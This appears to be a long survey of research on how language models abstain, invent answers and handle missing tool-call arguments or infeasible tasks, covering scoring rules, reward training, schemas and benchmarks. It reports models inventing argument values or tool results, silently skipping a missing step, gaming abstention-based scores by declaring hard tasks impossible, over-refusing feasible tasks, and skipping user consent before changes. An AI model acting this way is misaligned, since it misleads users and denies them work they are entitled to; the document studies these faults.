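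Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea, and some national exams use them. Kalai and colleagues build on this by stating the penalty in the question, so that a model can adapt to it. They also want developers of popular benchmarks to adopt this scoring, because separate hallucination tests have had little influence.

To see whether the rule would change which methods developers prefer, Kalai and colleagues tested a simple way to reduce errors on four leading models of the time. The model answers each question twice and abstains if the answers disagree. This lowered every model's score under ordinary grading but raised every score under a stated threshold of 0.5. Gemini 3 Pro's score fell from 0.71 to 0.61 under ordinary grading and rose from 0.46 to 0.55 with the threshold. A developer who looked only at ordinary accuracy would have rejected the method.

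### Whether models follow the threshold

The four models abstained more as the threshold rose, but not enough. At thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, all four scored below 0 without the double-checking, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) also found partial compliance in Gemma 27B, a mid-sized Google model. With no stated threshold, the model tended to abstain when its confidence fell below about 39%. With a stated threshold, it gave its own confidence only about two-thirds as much weight as the threshold.

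Smaller models may respond to a prompt's wording rather than its threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 0.75, they abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding a line that told them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the average to 91%. But with that line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point. Without the line, the models abstained slightly less at the higher threshold.

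A model might ignore the threshold because it can't judge how likely it is to be right. Moon therefore showed each model its own answer, stated the probability that the answer was right, and asked whether to give it or abstain. The average score was 0.037, on a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold. Two larger models did much better on this test, but they still hardly changed how often they abstained on ordinary questions.

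The threshold can also be applied outside the model. Moon had each model estimate whether its answer was right, adjusted the estimates using questions with known answers, and released only answers above the threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, this method released 46% of the answers, of which 71% were right, and scored higher than the "I abstain" line. But adjustments based on one set of trivia questions didn't always work on another. In one such transfer, the method scored worse at 0.75 than abstaining every time.

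### Training with a separate reward for abstaining

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained language models with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, which is the threshold rule with t = 0.5. For comparison, they trained other copies with a reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, including an abstention.

Both versions used GRPO, the group-based method from the rubric experiments. If a group consists of one wrong answer and one abstention, the two-way reward gives both −1, so training favors neither. With the three-way reward, the abstention scores above the group's average, so training makes it more likely.

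They trained two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, on one set of questions and tested them on that set and three others. In some tests, the models also received documents that might contain the answer. The table gives the average percentages of right and wrong answers, and the remaining responses are abstentions.

| Model | Original: right, wrong | Two-way reward: right, wrong | Three-way reward: right, wrong |
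|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, with documents | 37.7, 54.1 | 52.2, 47.7 | 44.4, 18.8 |
| Llama, without | 32.1, 53.1 | 36.7, 63.3 | 31.0, 20.5 |
| Qwen, with documents | 38.6, 46.5 | 47.9, 50.1 | 37.6, 14.6 |
| Qwen, without | 22.7, 61.4 | 28.6, 70.6 | 18.6, 12.9 |

The two-way reward almost eliminated abstentions. This is more direct evidence that right-or-wrong scoring teaches models to guess than the benchmark survey provides, though it covers only two small models. Compared with the two-way reward, the three-way reward lowered the share of wrong answers by 29 to 58 percentage points and the share of right answers by 6 to 10.

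These models don't seem to have abstained too often by the standard of their own reward. Only about 12% to 22% of the answers that the three-way reward replaced with abstentions would have been right, well below the break-even point of 50%. This is a rough estimate, because the two versions may have got different questions right. On school mathematics problems, which were not in the training data, the Llama model abstained only 2.7% of the time and got slightly more right than before. An older method, R-Tuning, teaches a model to say "I don't know" to questions it got wrong before training. The model trained that way abstained on 91.3% of the mathematics problems.

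Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining. If it is a, the break-even probability is (1 + a)/2. These are the results for Llama with documents, on the question set used in training:

| Reward for abstaining | Break-even | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

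They concluded that a reward of 0 was best because it gave the largest difference between right and wrong answers. But that measure counts an abstention as 0. If an abstention were worth half a point to the user, the model trained with a reward of 0.5 would score highest, by about 2 points. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) also found that developers can use this reward to trade off accuracy against hallucinations. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) applies the idea to a model that can stop partway through its reasoning. A fixed reward for stopping controls how often it does so.

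### When training collapses into constant abstention

*KARL* (2026) later found that the three-way reward can make a model abstain so much early in training that it never recovers. This happens because many groups contain only wrong answers and abstentions, and abstaining always scores above average in those groups.

Lowering the abstention reward doesn't help, because GRPO divides each answer's distance from the average by the spread of scores in the group. In a group with six wrong answers scored −1 and two abstentions, each abstention's adjusted score is about 1.73 whether abstentions earn 0 or −0.9, because the lower reward shrinks the distance and the spread by the same factor. Once the model always abstains, all the scores are equal, so the rewards can't move it back toward answering. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) describes a similar collapse in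 training that penalises errors, and proposes a fix.

*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the reward for abstaining during training, using the group of answers to gauge the model's confidence. The method kept the original accuracy and abstained more appropriately than the fixed three-way reward on only 17 of 31 datasets, so the improvement depends heavily on the kind of question.

Training a model to follow different thresholds is harder still. Moon trained a 7-billion-parameter model on prompts with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. At a new threshold of 0.3 it should have answered more questions than at 0.5, but it answered 17% instead of 31%. At 0.75 it answered about 1%, but more than 90% after Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt. The model had apparently learned to abstain in response to a particular prompt rather than to compare its confidence with the threshold.

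### Unknown answers, missing details and false premises

All these experiments treat abstention as one kind of answer, but a question can lack a definite answer for different reasons. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets that together contain more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, as well as answerable ones. It sorts the datasets into six types, three of which correspond to distinctions made earlier for databases.

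| Type | Example | Useful reply |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown answer | What did Julius Caesar eat on his tenth birthday? | Nobody knows |
| Missing details | How much of a drug should my dog get at 5 mg per kg? | How much does the dog weigh? |
| False premise | When did Marie Curie win her third Nobel Prize? | She won only two |

Caesar's meal and the dog's weight are both unknown, but the owner can supply the weight, so the model should ask for it. It should also ask when a tool call lacks a required value. The benchmark has separate types for details missing from the background information and for questions whose intention is unclear. Its remaining two types cover questions whose answers may have changed since training and questions that depend on personal opinion.

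Marie Curie won two Nobel Prizes, so the date of her third is an inapplicable value. "I don't know" would be a poor reply because it suggests that there is a date to find. The model should instead say that there was no third prize, and this correction should earn the same full point as a right answer. If a three-way grader counts the correction as an abstention, it scores 0, and the model has no incentive to give it over "I don't know".

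AbstentionBench doesn't separate the two replies either, since it counts both admitting ignorance and pointing out what is wrong with a question as abstention. A second model judges only whether the reply abstained, and its judgments agreed with human labels 88% of the time. Like SQL's null, the result doesn't record the reason. A high score on false-premise questions therefore shows that a model usually avoided a direct answer, but not whether it corrected the premise.

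Kirichenko and colleagues measured how often 20 models abstained when they should have. Models did well on questions with unknown answers, with almost perfect results on one dataset. They struggled with the other types of question. Missing details, false premises and matters of opinion were difficult even for Qwen 2.5 32B, the best model overall. On MediQ, a set of medical questions, models almost never abstained. Larger models were barely better, even across Llama models ranging from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters.

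One likely reason is that questions with no known answer often look unusual, while a question with a missing detail looks like an ordinary one. Training may also contribute. In one series of open models, early training on example conversations improved abstention for most types of question but made it sharply worse for questions with missing details. The researchers suggest that the examples included too few such questions.

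### Reasoning training and abstention

Developers train *reasoning models* to work through a problem in writing before answering. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from, and found that abstention on unanswerable questions was 24% lower on average in the reasoning models, although working through a problem might be expected to help a model detect a missing detail.

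The drop also occurred in mathematics and science, where the reasoning models were otherwise stronger. The researchers made some of these questions unanswerable by removing the background from ordinary problems and keeping only the final question. The models often invented the missing numbers. When one model was allowed to reason for longer, it got more of the answerable problems right but abstained no more often, and on one dataset less often.

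The models' written reasoning often contained doubts, but their final answers were definite. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also found that reasoning models have internal signs that a problem has no solution but fail to abstain. This suggests that the failure comes partly from how training rewards the final answer. A prompt describing when to abstain improved results without causing many unnecessary abstentions.

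The 24% figure comes from only two pairs of models, and all the models tested are now old. OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results at different levels of reasoning effort. The finding is a good reason to test new reasoning models for this fault, but it doesn't show how common the fault is in 2026.

### Error and abstention rates in late 2026

The most recent figures come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge in fields such as law, health and software. It gives 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention, and multiplies the average by 100. Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's leading public model, has the highest score, 67. It answers 79% of the questions correctly, so its score implies that it answers about 12% wrongly and leaves about 9% unanswered or only partly answered.

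This is a large improvement in a year. When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported a best score of 4.8 and only three models above 0. The comparison probably understates the progress, because the October 2026 version removed questions that had become too easy.

Language models still guess even as their knowledge improves. Fable 5.2 fails to answer 21% of questions correctly, and on more than half of those it gives a wrong answer instead of abstaining. Artificial Analysis calls this share the hallucination rate. Two versions of Google's Gemini 4 have the lowest rate, 4%, so a leading model can abstain on nearly every question it would otherwise get wrong.

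These questions all have answers, so the test doesn't measure how current models handle missing details or false premises.

### Arbitrary thresholds and easy abstentions

The choice of penalty can decide which model comes first. Compare Fable 5.2 with an imaginary, more cautious model that gets 60% right and 2% wrong:

| Threshold | Penalty for a wrong answer | Fable 5.2 | Cautious model |
|---|---|---|---|
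| 0.5 | 1 | 67 | 58 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 43 | 54 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −29 | 42 |

Kalai and colleagues accept that the thresholds are "somewhat arbitrary", but reply that a model can adapt to any threshold stated in the question, so one model could be best at all of them. Fable 5.2 might well abstain more if told that a mistake would lose 9 points. But this works only if models follow the threshold, and Moon's small models did not. People also rarely state a threshold when they ask a question, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge in the journal version. A single penalty treats all mistakes alike, although a wrong weight limit for a lift is much more dangerous than a wrong expansion of an acronym.

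A neutral score for abstaining has a different weakness. A program that replied "I don't know" to every question would score 0, which in November 2025 would have matched or beaten every model on AA-Omniscience except the top three. The hallucination rate is even easier to exploit, since the same program would have a perfect 0%. On an earlier version of the leaderboard, Artificial Analysis listed the lowest rate, 1%, for a model with only about 1 billion parameters. Models of that size store relatively few facts, so it probably abstained on most questions.

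A model that abstains on every hard question scores below the maximum, but the loss may be small. With a threshold of 0.75, a model with an 80% chance of being right would gain only 0.2 points on average by answering. Abstaining also scores 0 whether nobody can answer the question or the model could have solved it with more work. An agent can exploit this kind of scoring by declaring a difficult task impossible.

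Including a threshold of 0 among the tests, as Kalai and colleagues did, reveals when a model always abstains, because any right guess then scores higher than abstaining. Developers can also publish the shares of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately. Moon recommends reporting which questions a model answers and whether its choices change with the threshold, since a single line in the prompt could be enough to produce a high abstention rate.

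## Missing arguments in tool calls

A language model that answers a quiz question can reply "I don't know", but a model filling in a tool call can convey this only if the schema leaves room for it. Suppose a traveller writes "Book a flight to Paris", and the model has a booking tool with this schema:

```
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "destination": { "type": "string" },
    "date": { "type": "string" }
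  },
  "required": ["destination", "date"]
}
```

This is JSON Schema, which describes data in JSON, the text format most tool calls use. The named values in a call are its *arguments*. The traveller has given the destination but not the date, which is an unknown value because the traveller either has a day in mind or will have to pick one. The model could respond in several ways.

| What the model does | Does the schema permit it? |
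|---|---|
| Asks the traveller | Yes, because the schema covers only calls and the model hasn't made one |
| Looks the date up, for example in the traveller's calendar | Yes |
| Sends a default date that the designer has declared | Yes |
| Leaves the date out | No, because the date is required |
| Sends null | No, because null is not a string |
| Writes "not stated" as the date | Yes, because any string will do |
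| Invents a date | Yes |

The schema rejects a call with a missing or null date, though either would alert the booking program to the gap. It accepts an invented date. It also accepts "Not stated", but only because the designer didn't restrict the field to dates. A stricter schema would reject that text and still accept the invented date, just as a range check on latitudes rejects 999 but accepts an incorrect 38.

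A model can ask for a missing value only if the program around it doesn't force it to make a call. *Beyond Function Calling* (2026), a benchmark of agents with unreliable tools, forces a call, with the instruction to "never invent missing arguments". If a required value were missing, the model could obey only by sending an incomplete call. The benchmark therefore relies on earlier steps to have supplied every value.

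*SO-Bench* (2025), which tests how well models extract data from images, instead tells them what to put in a required field when the information is missing. If the schema declares no default, the model writes "#" in a text field, which most readers would recognise as a gap, like Date's "???". In a field with a fixed list of options, it picks the first one. An invoice with no visible payment status could be recorded as "paid" if that option is listed first.

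### Absent keys, nulls and reasons

Suppose the designer adds a return date to the booking tool. A call could omit it or set it to null:

```
{ "destination": "Paris", "date": "2026-12-18" }
{ "destination": "Paris", "date": "2026-12-18", "return_date": null }
```

In JSON, an omitted key and a null value are different data, but the format doesn't define what the difference means. In JSON Schema, the "required" list controls whether a key must be present, and the type controls whether its value may be null, so a designer can allow either form, both or neither. The receiving program can easily lose the distinction. In Python, for example, the usual way to read a key that may be absent returns None in both cases.

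JSON Merge Patch, specified in RFC 7396, is a format for changing part of a stored record. A key that is absent from the patch leaves the stored value unchanged, while a key set to null deletes it. If a booking has a return flight on 22 December, the patch `{"seat": "12A"}` changes only the seat, but `{"seat": "12A", "return_date": null}` also removes the return date. A model that used null to mean "the traveller didn't mention this" would delete the return date by mistake.

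Protocol Buffers, Google's format for exchanging data between programs, lost this distinction and later regained it. In version 2, a program could check whether the sender had set a field. Version 3 dropped the check for simple fields such as numbers and text. Senders omitted any number equal to 0, and receivers read an omitted number as 0, so a traveller with no luggage looked the same as one nobody had asked about luggage. Programmers worked around this by wrapping the number in its own message, because version 3 still recorded whether a message was present. Google restored the check for fields labelled "optional", as an experiment in 2020 and as a standard feature in 2021. Receivers can use it to tell whether the sender set a value, but not why a value is missing.

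OpenAI's strict mode for tool calls doesn't allow a call to omit keys. In its current guide, *structured outputs*, OpenAI promises that a model's output will always fit the schema, with no required key left out and no value from outside a fixed list of options (an *enum*). In the forum thread *API rejects valid JSON schema*, a developer complained that OpenAI's software had rejected a schema with an optional field. This happened because, according to the documentation, every field must be required, though a developer can imitate an optional one by letting it accept null as well as its usual type.

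Even the documentation's example seems to contain an error. As reproduced in *Clarity on "Optional" Parameters in Structured Outputs*, it defines a weather tool whose temperature unit may be text or null, but whose list of allowed values contains only "F" and "C". Under ordinary JSON Schema rules, a value must satisfy both conditions, so null would fail. OpenAI's software may be more lenient, but a developer who copied the example into another system could force the model to choose a unit.

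Strict mode is risky when combined with merge patches. A model asked to change only the seat must still send something for the return date, and null is the natural choice. If the booking program forwards the call as a merge patch, the null deletes the return flight. The program could remove the nulls first, but then a traveller could no longer cancel the return flight through that field.

HL7's health-record standard, FHIR, lets a required field go without a value if the sender gives a reason. The reason goes under a second key with an underscore in front of its name. For a patient who was asked for a date of birth and didn't know it, the record looks like this, with the web address that identifies the extension cut to its last part:

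```
{
  "resourceType": "Patient",
  "_birthDate": {
    "extension": [
      { "url": "data-absent-reason", "valueCode": "asked-unknown" }
    ]
  }
}
```

The code is one of the fifteen described in the first section. FHIR generally forbids null, except to keep list items aligned. For test results and other observations, the sender may give the reason for a missing result in a separate field, which must be left empty if the result is present.

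The return date shows what each encoding can convey:

| Encoding | One-way trip | Return date not mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Optional key | No key | No key |
| Required key that accepts null | null | null |
| Text in the original Protocol Buffers 3 | Empty text | Empty text |
| Reason code | "not-applicable" | "not-asked" |

In a booking tool, a trip-type field with the options "one way", "return" and "not stated" would be enough to show whether the model still needs to ask a question.

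### How a tool can ask the user

The Model Context Protocol is a widely used standard for connecting models to tools. A *server* offers the tools, and a *client* is the application the user sees. In the current version (Model Context Protocol, 2026), a server that needs a value from the user can answer a tool call with an "input required" result instead of an ordinary one.

For the Paris flight, the model calls the booking tool with only a destination. The server replies that it needs a date and describes a form for entering one. According to Model Context Protocol's *Multi-round-trip requests*, the reply can also contain a token that records the server's progress. The client shows the form to the traveller, then repeats the call with the answer and the token. *Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests* (Körbächer, 2026) describes how the original call stayed open in earlier versions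 while the user answered. The July 2026 version dropped that method, so older servers have to change.

Model Context Protocol (2025) introduced the protocol's three distinct replies. Glama's *client elicitation*, a copy of the documentation, suggests how a server should respond to each.

| Reply | What the user did | What the server should do |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | Submitted the form | Use the data |
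| Decline | Explicitly refused | Offer an alternative, for example |
| Cancel | Dismissed the form | Ask again later, for example |

Separating a refusal from a closed window can help a server avoid pestering someone who has already said no. But "decline" doesn't convey a reason. A traveller who hasn't chosen a date and one who would rather not share it may both press it, whereas HL7 has separate codes for these cases. The designer can partly fix this by adding an option such as "I haven't decided" to the form. Forms may contain only simple fields, and since Model Context Protocol (2025), servers may not use them to request passwords or payment credentials. Users must enter those on a separate web page.

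This works only if the model can make the first call without a date. If the tool's schema requires one, the model has to supply it before the server can ask, and the server can't tell if the date is invented. A designer who wants the server to ask should make the date optional in the tool's schema and required in the form. Some clients don't support forms, and the server isn't allowed to send them any, so it needs another way to report that the date is missing.

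In *System 1 agents* (2026), if a required argument is missing or uncertain, the program rather than the model asks the user for it, using a fixed message built from the argument's name and description. The model therefore never has to choose between asking and inventing a value, though the program still has to recognise that the value is missing.

### What models do when a request lacks a detail

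Xiong, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Butterfly Effects in Toolchains*, sorted the mistakes models make with arguments into five kinds: leaving one out, adding one the user didn't ask for, using a field name the tool doesn't have, sending a wrong value, and sending a value in the wrong format. They then took 600 successful runs for each of four models and changed one thing at a time, such as a tool's description or the user's request. In one test they deleted the last detail from the request, and in another they kept the details but added distracting text.

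| Model | Wrong value, detail deleted | Argument left out, detail deleted | Wrong value, distracting text added |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 58.8% | 10.2% | 20.7% |
| ToolLLaMA-v2 | 55.2% | 5.0% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50.5% | 9.2% | 19.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Plus | 44.3% | 2.8% | 11.7% |

When a detail was missing, the models were far more likely to send a wrong value than to leave the argument out. Few of the wrong values were close to the original. The models sometimes succeeded because the rest of the request still implied the detail. For example, a request that mentioned "Japanese language (ja)" still made sense without the code "ja". Models also sometimes found the missing value by calling another tool.

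The experiment probably overstates how often models do something unreasonable. Xiong and colleagues compared each value with the one in the original run, so a sensible default counted as wrong if it differed. Each test was a single request, with no user to answer questions. All four models are also old now.

### The Berkeley tests of missing arguments and functions

The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark of tool calling, includes conversations in which the model can ask for what is missing. In its missing-parameter test, the user leaves out a required argument and supplies it in the next message. In its missing-function test, the tool the model needs is unavailable for one turn and then appears. Each test has 200 conversations.

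The leaderboard's score doesn't show whether the model asked for the missing argument. After each turn, the leaderboard compares the state of the simulated system with the correct state, but it skips turns in which the model should have made no call. *Calibration is the Bottleneck* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that invented the access token "my_token" when it should have asked for one. The user then supplied the real token, the model repeated the call, and the conversation passed.

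Zhao and colleagues therefore also measured how often 26 models asked for the missing argument or refused the missing function. These are some of their results:

| Model | Asked for the argument | Passed that test | Refused the function | Passed that test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97.5% | 41.0% | 40.0% | 47.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.0% | 41.5% | 65.5% | 52.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 85.0% | 39.5% | 66.5% | 45.5% |
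| gpt-oss-20b | 76.0% | 42.5% | 3.5% | 42.0% |
| xLAM-2-70b | 8.5% | 74.5% | 17.0% | 76.5% |

xLAM-2-70b, which was trained specifically for tool calls, had the best pass rates and rarely generated questions. At least 66% of its missing-argument conversations passed without one.

Asking for a missing argument and refusing when a tool is missing also seem to be separate skills. GPT-5 almost always asked but refused less than half the time, while GPT-5.4 did better at refusing and much worse at asking. In one conversation, the user said to fill a car's tank without giving an amount, and the small model Qwen3-8B correctly asked how many litres. In a similar conversation where the refuelling function was missing, it skipped the refuelling without saying so and started the engine. Zhao and colleagues suggest that asking resembles ordinary conversation, while refusing goes against training that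 rewards models for making calls. *RealControlBench* (2026) also separates the two decisions, using "clarify" for a missing argument and "abstain" for a missing tool.

The percentages for asking are somewhat too high, because a conversation counted if the model asked at any point, even on the wrong turn. A recount by turn for seven model families gave the same overall pattern. How often a model asks also depends on the test. The 8-billion-parameter xLAM model asked in only 19.5% of the Berkeley conversations, but it asked on each of 36 customer-service tasks from another benchmark, τ²-bench.

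The software surrounding the model also affects the leaderboard's scores. In *UniACE*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the Berkeley tasks in a common test program. Gemini 2.5 Flash's score on multi-turn conversations rose from 36.3% to 61.4%, but its score for recognising that no available function was relevant fell from 93.7% to 77.7%.

An invented argument can pass only if it has no effect on the final state. *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks to add a company's shares to a watchlist without naming the company. The model assumes Apple and adds it. When the user then names Zeta Corp, the model adds that too, but Apple stays on the list. If a model invents an argument when booking a flight, it could buy a ticket that the traveller can't return.

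Telling a model to stop making calls is a crude remedy. Zhao and colleagues withdrew the first suspicious call in each conversation and told the model not to use a tool on that turn. Models asked or refused more often, but pass rates fell in 11 of 12 comparisons, largely because the instruction often came on turns that needed a call. When the researchers instead replaced calls only on turns where the benchmark's labels showed that the model should not make a call, pass rates rose in 11 of 12 comparisons, by up to 13 percentage points. A working agent has no such labels, so this is an upper limit on what better timing could achieve.

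Developers can also train models to ask for missing arguments. For *Simulating Complex Multi-Turn Tool Calling Interactions in Stateless Execution Environments* (2026), Crouse, Abdelaziz and colleagues generated practice conversations with missing arguments. In one, a user wants the monthly payment on a $35,000 car at 5.2% interest, and the assistant asks for the deposit and the length of the loan. Their data also includes calls that go wrong, such as one where the assistant logs a meal diary entry of 0 calories and gets an error message that the figure should reflect what the user actually ate.

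### Measuring invented values

Checking calls against a schema catches very few bad values. *Getting the Parameters Right* (Yu, Sun et al., 2026) found that only 2.1% of failed calls from seven leading models broke the schema. The rest fit the schema but contained wrong values, although many of these errors were in values the model could have worked out, not ones that were missing.

Researchers identify invented values in several ways. *CONFETTI* (Alkhouli, Margatina and colleagues, 2025) used a second model to flag arguments that nothing in the conversation supported. *ExtractBench* (2026) compares a model's output with a reference record and distinguishes a filled field, an explicit null and an absent key. If the reference has a null and the model supplies a value, *ExtractBench* counts a hallucination. If the reference has a value and the output lacks the key, it counts an omission. A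 single accuracy score would not distinguish adding false information from losing true information.

*EviBench* (2026), a benchmark on product descriptions, counts any value as a hallucination if the model should have abstained. It leaves out responses that don't fit the schema, so a model that refuses to fill in a misleading form gets no credit for it. The benchmark also reports the share of valid responses, which readers need alongside the hallucination rate.

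Looking a value up can fail too. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) tests whether a model invents a result when its tool times out, returns null or leaves out the field that the user wanted. Every retry fails the same way. Ivanov, Pletenev and colleagues' *ToolHACE* (2026) produces some errors by deleting fields from a tool's result. For example, the researchers take the red, green and blue values from a tool that converts printing colours to screen colours, and delete the red and blue. An answer that still gives all three includes two values that the model didn't get from the tool.

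### Experiments that change only the schema

Few experiments vary only whether a field is required or has an option for missing information. The clearest is *PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026), which tested 13 models on social media posts that showed, for example, 12,400 likes but none of the replies. The models had to describe how people had reacted, either in prose, in a schema that accepted "insufficient evidence" or null, or in a schema whose required fields had no such option. The table shows how often some of the models invented a reaction.

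| Model | Prose | Schema with a way out | Required fields only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95% | 100% | 100% |

GPT-5.5's results are strong evidence that a schema can make a model invent things, because the model was almost perfect whenever it had a way to abstain. Usman's broader claim that the form causes hallucination doesn't fit most of the other models as well. Eight of the nine open models already invented a reaction at least 82% of the time when answering in prose, so a schema could not raise that rate much. Adding "insufficient evidence" to the schema did not help most of them.

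Haiku scored 0% because it rejected the required schema in all 40 trials and explained in prose why it couldn't fill in the fields. A program expecting JSON would treat this as a crash. In a second test, with untranscribed customer calls, Opus did better by returning valid JSON of its own design, with the status "insufficient_data" and a reason, which a program could at least read.

The type of field also mattered. For the untranscribed calls, GPT-5.5 picked a customer mood from the required list in all 20 trials, often "frustrated". But in the free-text field for a quotation, it always wrote that no quotation was available. The flight schema's loose date field also lets a model write that the information is missing, and restricting the field to dates would prevent this. A designer who restricts a field should therefore add an option for missing information.

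Instructions were a weak substitute for such an option. In an earlier version of the task, telling models not to infer people's feelings cut invention in prose from 39% to 4%. With required fields, the instruction made no difference to four of the six models tested, though each model had only ten trials.

Usman also used software that prevents a model from writing anything outside the schema. Five small open models could choose "insufficient evidence" or null, but in 203 trials they never did so in the three fields that determined the score. They chose it 12 times in a less important field, about how controversial the post was. Usman concludes that the models avoid the option where it would mean not giving an answer. But a guess may simply have been more probable in those fields, and the counts don't show which explanation is right.

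The test used forms for extracting information rather than tool calls, and the models could not ask questions. The posts were artificial, and newer models have since replaced the ones that led the test. A direct test of the flight example would give a model the same request each time, allow it to ask questions, and vary only whether the date was required, optional, nullable or had a "not stated" option.

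*Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* (2026) found that nesting arguments, reordering them or removing their descriptions made little difference to task success for most of the nine models tested. *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (2026) added an optional "cc" field to an email tool and measured how often models chose that tool over one without the field. Neither paper tested whether models invented values for arguments, such as someone to copy in.

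### When guessing is better than asking

A booking agent that asked about the date, cabin, seat, meal, luggage and currency would be more tedious to use than a web form. A default is good enough for most of these. Codd accepted a default branch code based on the clerk's terminal, and an agent often has similar evidence, such as the traveller's previous bookings.

Researchers often judge a question by how much the answer is likely to improve the result, as *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) explains. In a simple version, let p be the probability that the agent's best guess is right, L the loss if it is wrong, and c the burden of a question on the user. Assuming that the user would answer correctly, the agent should ask if:

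(1 − p) × L > c

Suppose a question is as much of a nuisance as losing $2.

| Missing detail | Chance that the guess is right | Loss if wrong | Average loss from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 5% | $300 | $285 |
| Cabin | 95% | $30 | $1.50 |
| Currency for showing prices | 90% | $1 | $0.10 |

The agent should ask only about the date. Even if free cancellation reduced the loss from a wrong date to $5, guessing would still lose $4.75 on average, so asking would still be worthwhile. A schema that only marks all three fields as required gives the agent none of this information.

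Experiments support asking fewer, better questions. *Asking What Matters* (2026) found that on vague programming tasks, asking more questions often brought no improvement or made results worse. A model trained to ask relevant questions that users could answer matched GPT-5's success rate of about 37% while asking 3.0 questions per task, compared with GPT-5's 5.1. But asking too few questions also limits progress. In *LHAW* (2026), an agent made more progress when the person answering its questions was presented as a supervisor (64.9%) than as a busy executive (56%), although each question to the executive brought a larger gain.

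The share of vague requests that prompt a question is a poor measure on its own, because an agent that asked about everything would score 100%. *CLEAT* (2026) also tests agents on complete requests, where they shouldn't ask, and finds that agents with similar rates of asking could differ considerably in judgement.

An agent that guesses should at least say what it guessed. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) found that research agents usually answered vague questions without noticing the missing information. When they did notice, they usually stated an assumption and carried on instead of asking. In three of four conditions, answers with stated assumptions lost more quality than answers from agents that hadn't noticed the gap. This suggests that stating an assumption is not always enough. It doesn't show that stating assumptions is harmful, since agents may be more likely to notice serious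 gaps.

For a purchase, the agent can guess and ask for confirmation: "There's a flight on Friday 18 December. Shall I book it?" The traveller can answer in one word, and a wrong guess does no harm unless the traveller overlooks it. Many models don't reliably wait for the answer. The written policy in τ²-bench requires the user's consent before every change to the database, but the benchmark doesn't score whether agents obtain it. Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 obtained consent for all of its changes, while Qwen3-14B did so for 28.8% of its changes to airline bookings.

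For minor details such as the cabin class, the model can leave the argument out and let the booking program apply a declared default. The program can then report "economy (default)", so the traveller can see that nobody chose it. Since the default is in the program, every model that uses the tool gets the same one, and a designer can change it without retraining or prompting any of them.

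## Telling an agent how to report an impossible task

A task is *infeasible* if nobody can complete it as specified with the means available. The website may not offer the function, the user may lack permission, or the instructions may contradict each other. A booking agent that lacks a date can ask for one, but no answer would fix these problems. An agent may invent a result if it has no obvious way to report that a task is infeasible, but if reporting is very easy, it may give up on tasks it could have finished.

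### WebArena's "N/A"

For *WebArena*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) built working copies of several kinds of website, including an online shop, a discussion forum and a site for managing software projects. They wrote 812 tasks for agents to carry out on these sites, some of them deliberately unachievable. In one of the unachievable tasks, the agent has to find the contact number of OneStopShop, which isn't on the shop's website. The expected answer to every unachievable task is "N/A".

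The label "N/A" covers both unknown and inapplicable information. A shop that doesn't publish a phone number may well have one, so the number is unknown, whereas a setting that a website doesn't have is inapplicable. The instructions to the model that graded some of the answers define "N/A" as "not achievable", which fits both cases and, like SQL's null, doesn't specify the reason.

The agents' prompt included a hint to answer "N/A" if they believed a task was impossible. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, had called 54.9% of the feasible tasks impossible. They removed the hint and reran the tests. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed correctly.

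| | All tasks | Achievable | Unachievable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with the hint | 11.70 | 8.63 | 77.78 |
| GPT-4 without it | 14.41 | 13.02 | 44.44 |
| GPT-3.5 with the hint | 8.75 | 6.44 | 58.33 |
| GPT-3.5 without it | 6.16 | 6.06 | 8.33 |
| People with the hint | 78.24 | 77.30 | 100.00 |

These percentages imply that 36 of the 812 tasks were unachievable. Without the hint, GPT-4 completed 34 more achievable tasks and recognised 12 fewer unachievable ones. It still recognised 16 of the 36, by explaining why it couldn't do them, although nobody had told it this was an option. GPT-3.5 did better with the hint on both kinds of task. Without the hint, it tended to invent answers, repeat invalid actions or run out of steps.

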